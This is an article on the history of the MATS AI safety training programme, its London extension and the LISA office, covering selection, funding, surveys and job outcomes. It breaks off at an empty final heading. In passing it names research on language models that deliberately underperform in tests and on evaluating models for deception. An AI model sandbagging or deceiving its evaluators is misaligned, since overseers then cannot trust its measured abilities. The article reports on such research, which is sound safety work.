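# The MATS extension in London: LISA and the phases of the programme

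## What MATS is and how its phases follow one another

MATS is a nonprofit programme that trains people to do research in AI safety, the field that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It takes in new researchers in cohorts, pairs them with experienced mentors, and supports them through 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research in Berkeley, California, or in London. Some then stay on for an extension of several months. The extension has been based mainly in London, for much of that time at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a charity with a shared office for AI safety researchers and small organisations. MATS began in late 2021 as SERI MATS, a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and is now an independent charity. By MATS's own count, 631 researchers have taken part. The initials long stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment & Theory Scholars, but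 MATS's *Frequently asked questions* now gives the name as Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. MATS called its participants scholars for most of its history and now calls them fellows.

Any adult can apply to MATS. It doesn't require earlier work in AI safety, though it has mostly looked for people with some experience of technical research. Many scholars are still at university. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 48% of that winter's 63 scholars were working towards a degree.

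A mentor is a researcher, often at a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, who picks scholars from the applicants, helps them settle on a project and meets them for at least an hour a week. The arrangement otherwise varies a lot. When Rocket, Gil and colleagues surveyed the summer 2023 cohort for MATS, about a quarter of scholars reported total control over their research direction. Another quarter had picked a project from a list or received one from the mentor, and the rest were in between.

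The research manager is a member of MATS's staff who works alongside the mentor, usually meeting each scholar once a week to plan the project and help when it stalls. Until late 2023, MATS offered voluntary coaching instead. Coaches didn't tell mentors what scholars had said, on the reasoning that scholars hide their difficulties from people who will later judge them. As a result, mentors did not hear about problems they could have fixed. During the autumn 2023 extension, a staff member in London tried a compulsory weekly check-in with the scholars of Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, and sent Perez a weekly report on their progress and bottlenecks. Perez was delighted, and MATS made research management the standard from the next cohort on. Scholars valued it more modestly. In the winter 2023-24 survey, the median scholar put its worth at $1,000 and the time it had saved at 10 hours.

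### The sequence in 2022

SERI published a plan for the summer of 2022, the programme's second round and its first at full scale. Applicants would answer written questions set by each mentor. Those accepted would spend four weeks, from 6 June to 1 July, reading about a research agenda and discussing it online, for about 10 hours a week. From 4 to 15 July they would work with a mentor in a two-week "research sprint" to test the fit between the two. If that went well, they would move to Berkeley for eight weeks of intensive research, from 25 July to 16 September. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports a cohort of 31 scholars and seven mentors, and five weeks online instead of the planned six.

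A scholar therefore needed the mentor's approval twice, first on paper and then in person. SERI required this because mentors' time was its scarcest resource. It preferred turning away a strong applicant to admitting a weak one, and a two-week trial would waste less of a mentor's time than eight weeks with the wrong person. The plan had no formal extension phase, but it offered promising scholars continued funding after Berkeley, at the mentors' discretion.

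### The training phase and the gate after it

By the summer of 2023, the preparation had become a four-week online training phase, with 10 hours of work a week for the first two weeks and 40 for the last two. Scholars were supposed to take Alignment 201, a course from the provider AI Safety Fundamentals, in discussion groups and read whatever their mentors assigned. Around a quarter attended none of the four group sessions, and only about 15% attended all of them. Some mentors had told their scholars to prioritize other reading over the course.

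In its call for that cohort, SERI MATS (2023) wrote that scholars would move from training to research "by default". A commenter asked how far scholars could rely on this, having heard of people who kept the whole summer free and found out only near the end of training that they could not continue. The worry was fair, since training ran to late June and research was due to start on 3 July. Another commenter replied that the mentors would decide and that few of them planned to cut numbers. One who did was Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal parts.

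Of 461 applicants, 69 entered training and 60 took part in the research phase, so most trainees did advance "by default". According to Rocket and colleagues, those who did not advance came mainly from two mentors' streams (a stream is a mentor's group of scholars, with its own research agenda). In Nanda's stream, the chance of advancing was closer to even. MATS (2023) reported that nine of the 19 people who finished his previous training phase had gone on.

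Both selective mentors had told their trainees the odds beforehand, so rejection was less of a surprise, but those who were not selected still lost their summer. They did get a paid month of instruction from a leading researcher. Jay Bailey, whom Nanda did not select in an earlier round, said the month had helped to settle whether to stay in the field. MATS chose to print that testimonial, so it is weak evidence about how the others felt.

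MATS dropped the general training phase starting with the winter 2023-24 cohort. In October 2023 it was still planning a two-week version for 8 to 21 January, but the research phase began on 8 January instead, and seven weekly discussions of AI strategy replaced the training for everyone outside Nanda's stream. Rocket and colleagues attribute the change to lack of time and to scholars' feedback on the old course. The median scholar attended four of the seven discussions, and about half of the cohort wanted fewer. The calls for later cohorts, MATS (2024) and MATS (2025), go straight from applications to research, but both still offer a stipend for completing "the Training and Research Phases", which looks like leftover wording.

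Nanda still selected people between training and research, taking 30 for training that winter and 10 for research. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* describes the 2025 version of the training, by then called the "exploration phase". About 32 people spend three part-time weeks preparing and two full-time weeks on a research sprint in pairs, all online and paid, and the eight or so with the best sprint projects go on to research. Nanda acknowledges that some find this very stressful. He also reports that in one 2025 cohort five of the people who did not go on found other MATS mentors as a result, and that he helped eight to ten write papers from their sprints.

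### The sequence in 2026

Admission now has more steps, most of them before any mentor is involved. An applicant first fills in a general form for one or more tracks, which are broad research areas such as theory or policy and governance. Those who advance apply to particular streams within a track and may face coding tests, work tests, interviews and reference checks. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists seven tracks, including two that were new that season, biosecurity and the founding of new organisations.

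For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS has described the last step in more detail. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and a matching process uses both rankings to produce a single offer. In 2024, a scholar whom several mentors wanted could generally choose among them. The process still reflects the earlier concern for mentors' time. In 2022, mentors worked with people for two weeks to find out whether they could do research. Central tests now assess part of that ability before the mentor reads anything. They cannot show much about whether two people will work well together, which the two-week sprint was also meant to test.

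Accepted scholars go directly into the main programme, which lasts 10 to 12 weeks. They spend the first weeks choosing and narrowing a project. In the largest empirical stream of summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched ideas in one session. Scholars then had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Around the midpoint, each scholar hands in a research plan that sets out a threat model (how AI might cause the harm in question), a theory of change (how the research would help to prevent it) and the steps of the project. The programme closes with a symposium where scholars present their results to other researchers. Earlier cohorts gave ten-minute talks, while more recent ones have presented posters. MATS has used the research plans to help decide who may stay on after the main programme.

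In the extension, selected scholars continue their research projects with more independence and less of their mentor's time. It originally lasted about four months and now lasts 6 to 12. It starts about two weeks after the main programme ends, and MATS numbers it after the cohort it follows, so 5.1 is the extension of cohort 5.0. The extension is separate from the MATS Residency, which MATS launched in August 2026 for researchers who already have a substantial body of work.

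A 10-week project may need an extension mostly because of its schedule. If the plan is due at the midpoint, about five weeks remain for the experiments, the writing and the symposium. In a retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that almost all the scholars felt they had only begun to build momentum in the main programme and were far from publishable results. That is to be expected from people who had chosen to continue, but in the wider cohort, too, over 60% of scholars still named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field at the end of the main programme that winter. Even Nanda's scholars, who have already completed a sprint and often have a project when they start, frequently use an extension to finish their paper.

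### One cohort through the calendar

MATS planned its summer 2026 cohort to be its largest so far, with 120 scholars, and applicants could enter by two routes. MATS (2026) gives the application dates for most streams. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives those for Nanda's stream and the exact dates of the main programme. The dates from September 2026 onwards follow from the usual two-week gap and the length of the extension.

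| When | Most streams | Nanda's stream |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | General application, 16 December to 18 January | Applications due 23 December, decisions about 12 January |
| Late January to March | Tests, interviews and reference checks | Exploration phase, 2 February to 6 March |
| Mid-March to early April | Admission decisions | Decisions on the research phase, mid-March |
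| 1 June to 21 August | Main programme, with the research plan due about mid-July | The same |
| Early September 2026 | Extension begins | The same |
| Early March 2027 | End of a six-month extension | The same |
| Early September 2027 | End of a twelve-month extension | The same |

The general application form took an hour or two to complete, and the deadline was 18 January. Someone who applied that day should have heard the first-stage result by the end of the month. Tests and interviews could continue through March, and a final answer was due by early April, leaving about two months to arrange a move to Berkeley or London. The main programme then filled the summer. If the scholar applied for the extension and was accepted, December 2026 would be its fourth month. A full-year extension would end nearly 20 months after the original application, and the main programme would take up only 12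 weeks of that time.

The arrangement in the right-hand column also addresses much of the complaint from 2023. Nanda's candidates got their results in mid-March, about 11 weeks before the research began and around the time other applicants heard from their streams. The odds of getting in are no better than before, but rejected candidates still have the spring to find something else for the summer.

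MATS ran two cohorts a year until 2026 and has now moved to three, beginning with its first autumn cohort, a 10-week programme from 28 September to 4 December (MATS, 2026). MATS has scheduled a 12-week winter cohort for 19 January to 10 April 2027 and a summer cohort for 1 June to 20 August. A summer 2026 scholar with a twelve-month extension would still be working during all three of these main programmes, so MATS has to find desks for newcomers and several earlier cohorts at once.

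## The first London extensions and the founding of LISA

MATS scholars were doing extensions in London for about a year before LISA opened. In October 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $457,380 for Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, to provide office space and operations support for scholars who had started in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* doesn't number the cohort, but the dates suggest it was the one from summer 2022, since the next cohort did not reach Berkeley until 3 January 2023. Open Philanthropy also described the grant as following its support of April 2022, which, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*, was for the second cohort, the one that spent the summer in Berkeley. The London office was an addition to SERI's original plan for that summer.

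The organisers' call for applicants to the third cohort, *SERI MATS Program*, offered two months of research in Berkeley, until 24 February 2023, and "possible" extensions of two more months in Berkeley or London. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records a further grant of $245,000 to Conjecture in April 2023 for the London extension, numbered 3.1. MATS was not yet an independent charity, and other organisations received its funding. For the third cohort's programme, Open Philanthropy had given $1,538,000, about six times the London grant, to a different organisation, the nonprofit AI Safety Support.

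The 3.1 scholars shared their offices with ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a bootcamp that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work in AI safety. ARENA's second round ran for six weeks from 22 May 2023 in the shared offices, which were in a WeWork building at Moorgate in the City of London. The organisers expected 15 to 25 participants and hoped that sitting near working researchers would show them what a career in the field looks like. Open Philanthropy also gave ARENA $223,569 through Conjecture. Since the main programme had ended three months before ARENA began, 3.1 must either have started late or run past the two months stated in the call.

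Callum McDougall, who ran ARENA, later wrote that the talks and discussions in the shared offices helped participants form their own views and make useful connections. Several participants went on to jobs at Conjecture and at two new organisations: Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, and Leap Labs, which works on interpretability. They had also just completed six weeks of technical training, so it is hard to tell how much their office neighbours contributed.

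### LISA opens

LISA came out of this London operation. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, co-founders and co-directors of MATS, founded it with Mike Brozowski, who had managed MATS's business operations in London. Joe Murray, another member of the MATS London staff, became LISA's operations lead. James Fox, who was finishing a doctorate in computer science at Oxford, joined as research director. The company behind LISA dates from 19 June 2023, while ARENA was still at Moorgate, and the office opened in September. According to MATS's *Summer 2023*, the office was meant to be a research space for AI safety researchers and organisations in London and a place for MATS scholars to continue their projects.

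Fox, Brozowski and colleagues announced LISA publicly in February 2024, about five months after it opened. By then it had grown by word of mouth. Residents could use a desk with a monitor at any hour, in a private or open-plan room. They also got lunch and dinner, meeting rooms, and help with immigration and accommodation. LISA hosted talks by speakers such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Affiliate members, who had no desk, could also attend these talks. LISA planned to add fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation receives and administers grants for people without their own legal entity.

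A limited number of short-term visitors could use the office for free. Long-term residents paid rates that depended on their circumstances, and LISA invited people who couldn't pay to get in touch. It mostly admitted people with a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, which for a former MATS scholar could come from a MATS mentor. In choosing whom to admit, LISA drew on its founders' experience of selecting scholars and mentors for MATS.

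### Why London, and why an office

Fox and colleagues listed several advantages of London. It was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had offices. The British government had hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up an AI Safety Institute, and policy-makers and researchers were within half an hour of each other. Many engineers and researchers in the city were keen to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California, because of visas, partners or family.

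Immigration rules probably mattered most for MATS. Fox and colleagues singled them out as the reason the MATS extension and similar programmes came to London regularly, since Britain was easier to enter than the United States. They also counted the programmes' regular presence as an advantage of the city, which is a little circular, because the people who ran MATS had founded LISA partly to house its scholars.

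Fox and colleagues argued for an office because many strong researchers finish MATS, or a relevant PhD, and then can't find a job in AI safety, as existing organisations and universities have few openings. Those who carry on alone are less productive because they have nobody nearby to give quick criticism of an idea or help with software. They may also have to set up a legal entity before they can take a grant, and they struggle to find co-founders without an existing network. An ordinary shared office solves little of this, partly because some research conversations are too sensitive to hold among strangers. London had no other office that admitted only AI safety professionals.

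I think the argument is stronger about isolation than about jobs.

Office space gives researchers people to work alongside and a better chance of being noticed by an employer, but it doesn't provide a salary. LISA proposed paying ten people through year-long fellowships of about $100,000 each, but only in the largest of the three budgets it put to funders.

Fox and colleagues also answered two objections. The first was that companies would hire all the best researchers anyway, leaving LISA with the rest. They replied that they would be glad to see residents hired, and that many lines of research had no support in industry. The second was that the government's AI Safety Institute made LISA redundant. They replied that the institute concentrated on evaluating the most advanced models, while LISA was a place for fundamental research, and that Apollo Research, a LISA member, was a partner of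 the institute.

The subjects were not divided this cleanly. Apollo itself evaluates models. LISA's first MATS residents came from the summer 2023 cohort, and about a third of that cohort's projects evaluated or demonstrated what models can do. The difference in function is more convincing, because a government institute employs staff to do its own work and cannot house independent researchers who are between a programme and a job. It could hire them, though, and by early 2024 it had already hired people from LISA.

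### Ties to MATS and other organisations

MATS and LISA were separate bodies with overlapping leadership. Kidd and Smith were both unpaid directors of LISA while they ran MATS, and MATS still lists Kidd as a member of LISA's board. LISA's first advisory board brought in its other main members:

| Adviser | Organisation | Its connection with MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research | MATS counts it among the organisations its alumni co-founded |
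| Jessica Rumbelow | Leap Labs | The same; MATS also calls it a spin-out |
| Callum McDougall | ARENA | Shared offices with 3.1; McDougall was also one of Nanda's MATS scholars |
| Jamie Bernardi | BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety | A fellow member of LISA |
| Henry Sleight | MATS | Its only staff member in London during 4.1 |

The advisers decided on new members together with LISA's research and operations directors. A scholar in the extension worked beside several possible employers, and those employers helped choose who else worked there. This made it easier to find a colleague or a job, but it also meant that people with similar training and connections were selecting one another. LISA acknowledged that it would need to guard against groupthink, and proposed to do so by supporting many different lines of research and accepting that some would fail.

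LISA and MATS also relied on the same large funder, Open Philanthropy, which paid for LISA's first six months along with Lightspeed Grants, a smaller grant programme. In a later appeal, LISA put the cost of staff and a basic office for 120 researchers at $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 per researcher. Subsidised space for individuals and new organisations would raise the total to $2.28 million, and the fellowships would bring it to $3.74 million.

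Open Philanthropy's first grants were well below those sums. It gave $237,000 in November 2023 and £563,600 (about $739,000) in July 2024, the latter according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI General Support*. Together, the two grants came to less than one year of the basic budget. LISA also had income from residents and was applying to other funders, so it may still have covered its costs. The next general grant, in March 2025, was much larger, at £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million), according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*. A separate grant of £640,000 over two years was specifically for the shared office, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space*.

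LISA became a registered charity on 14 January 2025, about 16 months after it opened. Its Charity Commission register entry, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, is under its legal name. The entry says the charity's objects are to advance education in AI safety, through research and contributions to public debate, and to protect the public's safety and health by contributing to the safe development, use and regulation of AI. It lists five trustees, including Kidd but not Smith. The chair is Charles Ciumei, a senior barrister. Another trustee is Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley.

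### The 4.1 extension

The summer 2023 scholars were the first to do their extension at LISA. Of the 60 scholars in the main programme, 33 applied to continue and 27 did not. MATS accepted 25 of the applicants, though it later put the number at 26.

MATS's executives based their decisions mainly on the mentor's endorsement, the grade of the research plan and whether the scholar had already secured outside funding. Endorsements alone did not distinguish applicants very well, because mentors were enthusiastic about nearly everyone. They rated their support for a scholar's research continuing at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of scholars.

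One MATS staff member and seven alumni graded the plans, which averaged 74 out of 100. Scholars tended to lose marks on the threat model and the theory of change, and did better on the project itself. The grades were a noisy measure because some scholars neglected the plan, since they already had funding and expected the plan to count for little, and some mentors told their scholars to put the research first.

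Outside funding usually meant a grant from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects. MATS valued these grants partly as an independent judgement of the research. It encouraged scholars to apply, and a grant-maker from the Long-Term Future Fund held a workshop for them on how the fund made decisions. Many scholars reused parts of their research plan in the application, so the plan's grade and the grant decision were often based on much the same text. The arrangement also gave outside funders considerable influence over who stayed, since a scholar with a mentor's support and a good plan could still be at a disadvantage without a grant.

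The extension ran from 18 September 2023 to 1 January 2024. Sixteen scholars worked at LISA, two at FAR Labs (FAR AI's office in Berkeley) and seven remotely. MATS expected them to turn their projects into publications, usually their first, and to plan their careers. Those in London had short daily meetings, help when a project got stuck, career coaching, and a programme of talks and workshops. MATS had only Sleight there to support them, and relied on LISA for the office.

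In a testimonial that LISA published, Sleight wrote that 4.1 "would not have been possible without LISA". Scholars had told MATS that they were more productive in the office, and many had found collaborators there. One took a job at a member organisation, and several others joined research projects with LISA members they had not worked with closely before.

The claim that 4.1 would have been impossible is too strong if taken literally. MATS had already run two extensions in London without LISA, and nine of the 25 scholars spent this one elsewhere. The claim that one person could not have run an office and supported 16 researchers at the same time is more plausible. The job and the collaborations are more concrete, but some of those scholars might have found similar opportunities in another office. LISA offered no comparison group, and Sleight did not describe how the scholars in Berkeley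 or at home fared.

LISA published similar testimonials from Apollo, Leap Labs, ARENA and BlueDot Impact, which praised the conversations over lunch and the relief from office chores. Rumbelow wrote that Leap Labs had met its first full-time research hire, a graduate of ARENA, in the office. Apart from BlueDot's, all the members' testimonials, including the one from MATS, came from people on LISA's advisory board, who knew the office well but had also helped to set it up.

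In another set of testimonials from LISA, Nanda, a visitor, praised the work of McDougall and Arthur Conmy, two MATS scholars who had used the office, on the paper *Copy Suppression*. LISA's funding appeal listed that paper and four others as recent work by authors based mainly at its office. The other four came out in September 2023, the month LISA opened, so their authors must have done most of the research before moving in.

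## The spring 2024 extension at LISA

Extension 5.1 is the best documented, because MATS wrote a retrospective on it and followed up with its scholars about five months after it ended. It followed the winter 2023-24 main programme and ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024, with 36 scholars, up from 26 in 4.1. Scholars could start later, and MATS deliberately gave them little structure. Conference deadlines strongly influenced their work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, took submissions until 22 May, so scholars who started on 1 April had about seven weeks to finish a paper for it.

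### How MATS chose the scholars

MATS kept the criteria it had used for 4.1: a mentor's endorsement, a research plan that alumni and other contractors had graded well, and outside funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Of the 63 scholars in the main programme, 50 applied and MATS accepted 36 of them (72%). That is close to the rate for 4.1, when MATS accepted 25 of 33 applicants, and a little below the roughly 80% that MATS's *Summer 2026* gives for recent cohorts.

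Funding probably decided most admissions to the extension. Mentors were again enthusiastic about nearly everyone, giving an average answer of 8.1 out of 10 when MATS asked how strongly they believed a scholar should get further support. The research plans had a median grade of 76 out of 100, and Rocket and colleagues wrote that the grades informed acceptance decisions only "occasionally". A grant, however, nearly guaranteed a place. According to the early 2024 version of MATS's *Program Overview*, scholars with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund would continue into the extension, pending their mentor's review.

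Forty-two scholars applied to the fund for the extension and 30 were successful. Another five already had grants they could use, so at least 35 had funding, and MATS accepted 36. The match could be partly coincidence, because MATS didn't publish who was in both groups and Open Philanthropy may have paid for some of the 36. The simplest reading is still that the scholars who continued were almost exactly those who had grants.

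### What it meant for a funder to decide

While MATS wanted to know whether a scholar would benefit from four more months, the Long-Term Future Fund had to decide whether those months were a better use of its money than the other requests it received, which included biosecurity research, YouTube channels and meetups. In the fund's report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe how its bar for funding moved for reasons unrelated to any applicant. The bar rose several times because the fund was short of cash, peaked around September 2023, and had returned to its early 2023 level by the time of the report, which was fortunate timing for the 5.1 scholars.

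The fund had also become stricter about mechanistic interpretability, on the grounds that other funders and employers now supported it. In a comment on the winter retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, Ryan Kidd put interpretability at 44% of the cohort's research. Some interpretability scholars may have missed a place at MATS because their subject had become popular elsewhere. The effect was probably not large, since the fund called the change mild to moderate and gave at least one extension scholar $60,000 for interpretability work.

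The fund acted as the outside check that MATS wanted, since it turned down 12 of the 42. But MATS and the fund were not very independent of each other. MATS had designed its research plan around the fund's application form. When the fund's managers considered paying a Stanford student's master's fees, they compared the student with "marginal MATS graduates", and noted as a drawback that the student might have less relevant mentorship than people in the MATS extension. So the prospect of a place in the extension could help a scholar win the grant they needed to get that place.

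The fund approved 71% of the MATS scholars who applied. Its overall approval rate in the period the report covers was between 19% and 24%, depending on whether one counts applications it rejected without a full review. MATS had already picked its scholars from 429 applicants, so they were likely to do better than average.

The grants were also what scholars lived on. Zhang and colleagues list six, awarded in March and April 2024, that name the MATS extension as their purpose:

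| Research | Grant | Length | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting the misuse of language models and removing knowledge from them | $15,075 | 4 months | $3,769 |
| Making models safer by training them against disturbances to their internal states | $23,159 | 4 months | $5,790 |
| How values develop in machine-learning systems | $17,500 | 3 months | $5,833 |
| Personas, and models that deliberately underperform in tests | $30,458 | 4 months | $7,615 |
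| Whether language models recognise their own writing, and what that means for safety | $34,100 | 4 months | $8,525 |
| The internal workings of Mamba, a type of language model | $60,000 | 6 months | $10,000 |

The stipend in the main programme had been $4,800 a month, but MATS had also provided housing, food and an office. In London, scholars received individual invoices for using LISA. Some of the difference between the grants may come from computing costs, which can be high in this kind of research. Even so, two people on the same programme could have very different amounts to live on.

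Three of the six grants date from April, when the extension had already started, which left little time to arrange a move to London. One scholar's research manager could not answer questions about the extension application, so the mentor had to contact the people in charge of extension decisions.

MATS taught scholars how to apply for grants. At the start of the winter programme, 69% felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Over the same ten weeks, however, more of them came to see funding as an obstacle to their careers, and a well-written application doesn't help much if the fund has run out of money. The arrangement also left the extension dependent on a fairly small funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, which is now closing, according to its *Closing the LTFF*.

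### London, Berkeley or remote

MATS reported that 45% of the scholars (about 16 people) worked at LISA, 11% (about four) at FAR Labs in Berkeley and 45% (about 16) remotely. LISA had also housed 16 scholars during 4.1. The extension had since grown by about ten people, mostly in remote work. The plan had been for somewhat more scholars to work at LISA. A few weeks into the extension, Rocket and colleagues still counted 56% of the cohort there, which would have been about 20 people.

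Scholars who chose London did so partly because others were going there. London was also the largest AI safety hub outside the San Francisco Bay Area, according to MATS, and some scholars had mentors in British or nearby time zones.

Visas mattered too. MATS wrote that a scholar could at the time get a visa to do independent research in Britain for up to six months, while the United States typically limited visits by non-citizens to three. Three months is long enough for a ten-week main programme but too short for a four-month extension.

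Visas were also one of the main reasons scholars gave for working remotely, along with personal circumstances. Some remote scholars already lived in the United States and preferred to stay where they were rather than go to Berkeley. MATS didn't usually pay for other offices, though some remote scholars got access to shared offices such as FAR Labs or Constellation, another AI safety office in Berkeley.

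Not everyone who signed up for LISA went there regularly. MATS found that 58% of the London group used the office regularly, 25% less often, and 17% hardly or not at all. It didn't say how many people these figures covered, but they match seven, three and two people out of 12. If that is right, they cover at most three quarters of the London scholars, and only seven people are known to have used the office regularly.

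### Less mentoring and more management

Mentors were less involved in the extension. In the winter main programme, they had spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each scholar. MATS gave no figure for the extension, but former scholars advised their successors to plan for a mentor's absence and to agree beforehand on how much help to expect.

Research managers filled part of the gap. MATS expanded its London team from one person to two and offered research management to everyone by default. The managers worked more closely with mentors than they had in 4.1 and helped with conference papers. Many scholars found them more useful than in the main programme, mainly because the mentors were around less. Scholars mentioned emotional support and help with choosing priorities and keeping to their plans. A few were independent enough to need very little of this.

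Scholars found most of their company at LISA. The MATS team in London started a session of short talks every Tuesday, which it later handed over to LISA, and on Thursdays LISA hosted longer talks by organisations such as Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact. MATS also arranged a visit to Google DeepMind's London offices, where scholars could pitch their projects to safety researchers. The visit was a good opportunity for those who wanted to work at such a company, but MATS did not trace any job or collaboration to it.

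Nobody dropped out. Scholars liked having fewer events and obligations than in Berkeley, and more time to finish experiments. One scholar, Sara Price, called the extension "the most valuable part of MATS" because it left more time to explore independently and to work with people from other streams. Roughly equal numbers of scholars felt that what they had produced fell short of, met or exceeded their original goals.

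### Papers

Sixteen scholars, mostly from LISA, answered a MATS survey towards the end of the extension. Eighteen answered a follow-up survey and took part in interviews about five months later, in late 2024.

About 75% of the scholars had published their research in some form, including blog posts and computer code as well as papers. MATS gave two incompatible figures for conference papers. In the summary of its retrospective, it reported that 57% of those who had published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all scholars. In the main text, it reported that 57% of the whole cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper. If both figures refer to all 36 scholars, they differ by about five people.

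It isn't clear which figure is right, or which group either one describes. Three quarters of 18 is 13.5, so the 75% can't be an exact share of those who answered the follow-up. MATS also didn't say whether it counted papers at conference workshops, which are usually easier to get into than the main conference. The safest conclusion is that a large share of the scholars, perhaps about half, got a paper through some kind of peer review within about eight months of starting the extension.

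That is still a good result for people who were mostly new to the field, but it is lower than their mentors had predicted. Midway through the winter main programme, mentors thought that 43 of 56 scholars could have a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to. The prediction also covered scholars who did not do the extension, and the year was not quite over when MATS collected the results.

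### Jobs

In the exit survey, about 43% of scholars gave either an existing safety organisation or an engineering job outside safety as their first choice for the next step, and about 56% gave one of these as their second choice. The median scholar rated their certainty about their plans at 6.5 out of 10. At least 60% worried about having enough technical experience, because leading AI companies often asked for three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering. Scholars from outside the United States regularly mentioned visas, location and money.

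By December 2024, 61% of those who answered the follow-up (11 of 18) were working full-time on AI safety, and another 22% (four) were doing some work related to it. The retrospective describes their jobs slightly differently in its summary and its main text:

| Situation | Summary | Main text | People out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 22% | 4 |
| No paid work | 17% | 17% | 3 |
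| Technical AI safety organisation | 6% | Not given separately | 1 |
| Established organisations of any kind | Not given | About 17% | 3 |
| Industry, outside AI safety | 6% | Not given separately | 1 |
| Co-founder of a new safety organisation | One person | One person | 1 |

The figures of 6% and 17% may both be correct, if "established organisations" includes employers that do not work on safety. One scholar, for example, had joined a leading AI company in a technical role unrelated to safety. But a reader of only the main text could easily think three of the 18 had found jobs at safety organisations, when the summary supports only one. The summary's categories also leave two people unaccounted for.

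MATS found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models) and had done so. Several had tried, and at least one who had hoped to join a lab was out of work. The mentors had also been much more optimistic about this, judging that 23 of the 56 scholars could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. Some may have succeeded later, since hiring can easily take longer than five months, and half of the extension scholars did not answer the follow-up. The full-time figure of 61% also looks less secure because a third of the respondents were doing independent research, which usually depends on getting another grant.

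### How much the figures can bear

Only 18 of the 36 scholars replied, so the missing answers could change almost any of these results. The true share working full-time on AI safety could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the other 18 were, to 81%, if all of them were. People with good news are probably more willing to report it, so the real figure may well be below 61%. MATS acknowledged the small sample and the possible bias. It added that the results matched its staff's impressions and informal conversations with alumni, but those conversations may have had the same bias.

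A larger problem is that MATS did not use a comparison group. The winter cohort included 27 people who did not do the extension, of whom 13 never applied. The other 14 would have been an especially useful comparison, since many probably had equally enthusiastic mentors and missed out mainly because they did not get a grant. If they published nearly as much by December, the extension added little, but MATS did not report what they did next.

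In a survey MATS carried out earlier in 2024, 68% of 72 alumni of the first four programmes had published alignment research, and 78% were working on alignment, either for an organisation or independently. The 5.1 figures look similar or slightly better, but the comparison is rough because the alumni had had longer to publish and find work, some of them had also done an extension, and fewer than half of those eligible had replied.

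It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from MATS rather than from the grant. Four months of paid research time will produce papers in many settings. Scholars credited their research managers and the people around them, and one wrote that an organisation had hired them "probably only" because of MATS. The 16 remote scholars had less of this support, so comparing them with the 16 at LISA could have been informative, but MATS couldn't do this because the exit survey reached mostly the LISA group.

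### Complaints and proposed changes

Some scholars felt isolated during the extension or missed the energy of working together in Berkeley. The more flexible arrangement suited people who already knew what they were doing but was harder for those who needed colleagues and deadlines. Scholars suggested regular research discussions, especially for those working remotely, and optional milestones tied to conference deadlines. MATS proposed trying these, along with formal events at the start and end of the extension, while keeping most of the freedom scholars liked.

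Most complaints about research management concerned how to use it. Scholars, especially junior ones with little experience of being managed, did not always know what to ask for. MATS planned to publish a clear overview of what managers could do, with examples, and to add staff for career coaching, paper writing and project management. Scholars also wanted managers to approach them more often so that nobody would "fall through the cracks", which suggests that some missed out on support even though it was offered to everyone by default.

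In one case, new scholars spent several weeks on avoidable work because nobody had introduced them to an earlier scholar whose research they were extending. MATS thought it could make such introductions when the same manager knew both projects, but expected that tracking projects across whole cohorts would be difficult. It hoped mentors would help.

Career preparation was the most serious weakness. MATS described the unemployment of the three alumni as a partial failure of its own arrangements for people leaving the programme. During the extension, research managers could encourage scholars to think about jobs, but MATS had no organised process for this, and some scholars had no backup when their first plan failed. MATS proposed regular career coaching, help with job applications, and earlier identification of people at risk because of visas, skill gaps or vague plans.

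This would probably help individual scholars, especially those who had been counting on a single employer. It would help the group less because, as MATS pointed out, there were fewer safety research jobs than people who wanted them. A well-coached scholar may get a job that another scholar would have had. Alumni also asked for mentoring and research management to continue after the extension, but MATS doubted that this would be worth the cost.

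Scholars had said they worried about grants and financial risk, but none of the main proposals addressed the requirement for outside funding. MATS still based its decisions for the cohort 7 extension largely on mentors' endorsements and external funding.

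## The funded extension of 2025 and 2026 and MATS's own London office

Cohort 7, which did its main programme from January to March 2025, was the last that MATS recruited on the old terms. The call for applicants offered a four-month extension, in London by default (MATS, 2024). Six months later, the call for cohort 8 offered 6 to 12 months. London was still the default, but a double-blind review of the research plan had replaced the outside grant as the second main criterion. The call for summer 2026, which closed in January 2026, described the extension as "fully-funded".

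### Who pays, and how much

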